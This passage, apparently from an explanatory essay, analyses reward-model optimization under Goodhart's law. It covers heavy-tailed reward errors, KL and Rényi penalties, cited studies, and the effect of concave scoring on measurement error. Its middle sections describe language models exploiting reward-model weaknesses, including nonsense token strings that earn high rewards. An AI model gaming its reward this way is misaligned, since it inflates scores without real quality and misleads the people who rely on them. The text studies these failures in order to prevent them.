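| Change in the model | Drift if the chance of exceeding t is 1/t³ | Drift if it is e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of responses score above 1,000 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
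| 0.001% of responses score above 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the heavy-tailed case, the drift almost disappears as the responses become rarer and more extreme. If the enormous rewards come from errors, true quality hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes quality rise without limit.

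A bounded reward prevents the catastrophe only if the bound applies to each response (*ex post*), as the log-sigmoid's ceiling does. If the bounded function applies to the average instead, the model can still easily raise the average through rare, enormous errors in the reward.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that their rewards looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best sequence 1 percent of the time would have raised the reward by a few hundredths of a point while causing more than 13 units of drift.

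But other researchers had seen true quality fall as models were optimized for such rewards. Kwa and colleagues suspect this happens because the errors depend on quality. Suppose that only options of middling quality have errors, and that these errors vary more than quality does. The very highest scores then come from middling options, even if the errors are light-tailed and average zero.

Later work examines this dependence and the shape of the tails:

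- El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimizing is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the error determines which one applies.
- Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption that errors are independent of the goal. In one of their cases, large errors are likeliest when the goal is low. With one choice of their parameters, true levels average 1 to begin with, but only about 0.0001 among options whose readings exceed 100.
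- Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, trained a small language model on rewards that they had deliberately made heavy-tailed.

Zhang and colleagues raised the size of each reward to a power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. With a power of 8, a reward of 1 stays at 1 and a reward of 2 becomes 256. This preserves the ranking of responses but widens the gaps between large rewards, which a concave function would shrink. With the usual KL penalty, the training reward kept rising, while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed.

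They also found heavy tails without stretching the rewards, by training a model to exploit a reward model's weaknesses with token strings that can be nonsense. Kwa and colleagues' reassuring measurements may therefore not hold once a model learns to exploit its reward model.

Zhang and colleagues keep the reward and change the penalty to the *Rényi divergence*, which gives more weight to large increases in a response's probability. In the heavy-tailed column of the table above, the drift is 11.5 and 18.4 under a Rényi penalty of order 2, instead of 0.15 and 0.0003. With this penalty, the independent score in both experiments generally rose and levelled off instead of collapsing. But that score came from another reward model, which could share some of the first one's errors.

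### Real gains, and errors near zero

A concave curve discounts large gains whether or not they are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, for which huge gains and losses do happen. If its designers restrict its rewards to a fixed range, the agent has no reason to take those gains and losses into account.

Concave scoring can guard against measurement errors, but it can also lead us to save far fewer lives on average. Suppose one medical project has a 1 percent chance of saving 10,000 lives and another is certain to save 10. The first saves 100 lives on average. If we score each outcome by ln(1 + lives), the first project has an expected score of 0.09 and the second 2.40, so we would choose the second. That is a good choice if 10,000 was a typing error, but if the figure was right, we would save 90 fewer lives on average.

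Whether to trust a huge reading depends on whether huge true values are more common than huge errors. In the theory that *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes, optimizing the measure stays useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the error, and becomes useless or harmful as the error's tail grows heavier in comparison. The curve doesn't show which tail is heavier, so someone has to check the instrument or look at past errors.

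A concave function gives measurement errors more weight near the bottom of the scale. If a true level of 10 is measured as 9.1, its logarithm falls by 0.09, but the same size of error at a true level of 1, measured as 0.1, lowers the logarithm by 2.3. A small error at a level of 0.1 counts 100^ε times as much as the same error at 10, which is 10 times for square roots, 100 times for logarithms and 10,000 times at ε = 2.

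Measuring one goal badly can reverse a choice. Adding the logarithms of the scores ranks options by their product, so (1, 20), with a product of 20, beats (3, 3), with a product of 9. If the 1 is mismeasured as 0.1, the first product drops to 2 and (3, 3) wins. The plain sum of the first option only drops from 21 to 20.1, so it still ranks first by that measure.

Measurement errors that average zero also do harm. If a true level of 1 is equally likely to read as 0.1 or 1.9, its logarithm averages −0.83 instead of 0. With the same errors of ±0.9 around a true level of 10, the average logarithm is only 0.004 too low. A goal that is both low and badly measured therefore looks worse on average than it is, and options that neglect it slightly can lose to options that are worse overall. Under logarithms, a false reading of zero rules out an option however well it does on other goals.

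Adding a constant before taking the logarithm, as UNDP does with years of schooling, makes the score less sensitive to measurement errors near zero. With ln(x + 1), misreading 1 as 0.1 lowers the score by 0.6 instead of 2.3. But a real fall from 1 to 0.1 also lowers the score by only 0.6, so the rule gives less protection to a goal that is truly close to zero.
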